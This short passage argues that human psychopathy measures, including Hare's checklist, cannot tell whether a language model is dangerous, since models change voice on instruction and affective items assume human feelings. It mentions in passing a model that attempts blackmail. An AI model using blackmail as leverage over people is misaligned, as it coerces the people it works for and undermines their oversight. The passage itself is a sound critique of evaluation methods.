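Psychopathy questionnaires are useful because people's answers correlate with how they live and with what others say about them. If a language model took one, we couldn't assume that its answers had the same correlations. The model can also write in the voice of a kind person or a callous one on request, so its score would depend on its instructions.

Hare's checklist is no better, since several of its items concern events in a human life, such as marriages and parole. Even the affective items are designed for humans, because a clinician rates someone's feelings as shallow by comparing them with what people normally feel. If language models have no feelings, all of them lack remorse and empathy, whether they behave considerately or attempt blackmail, so those items could not distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.
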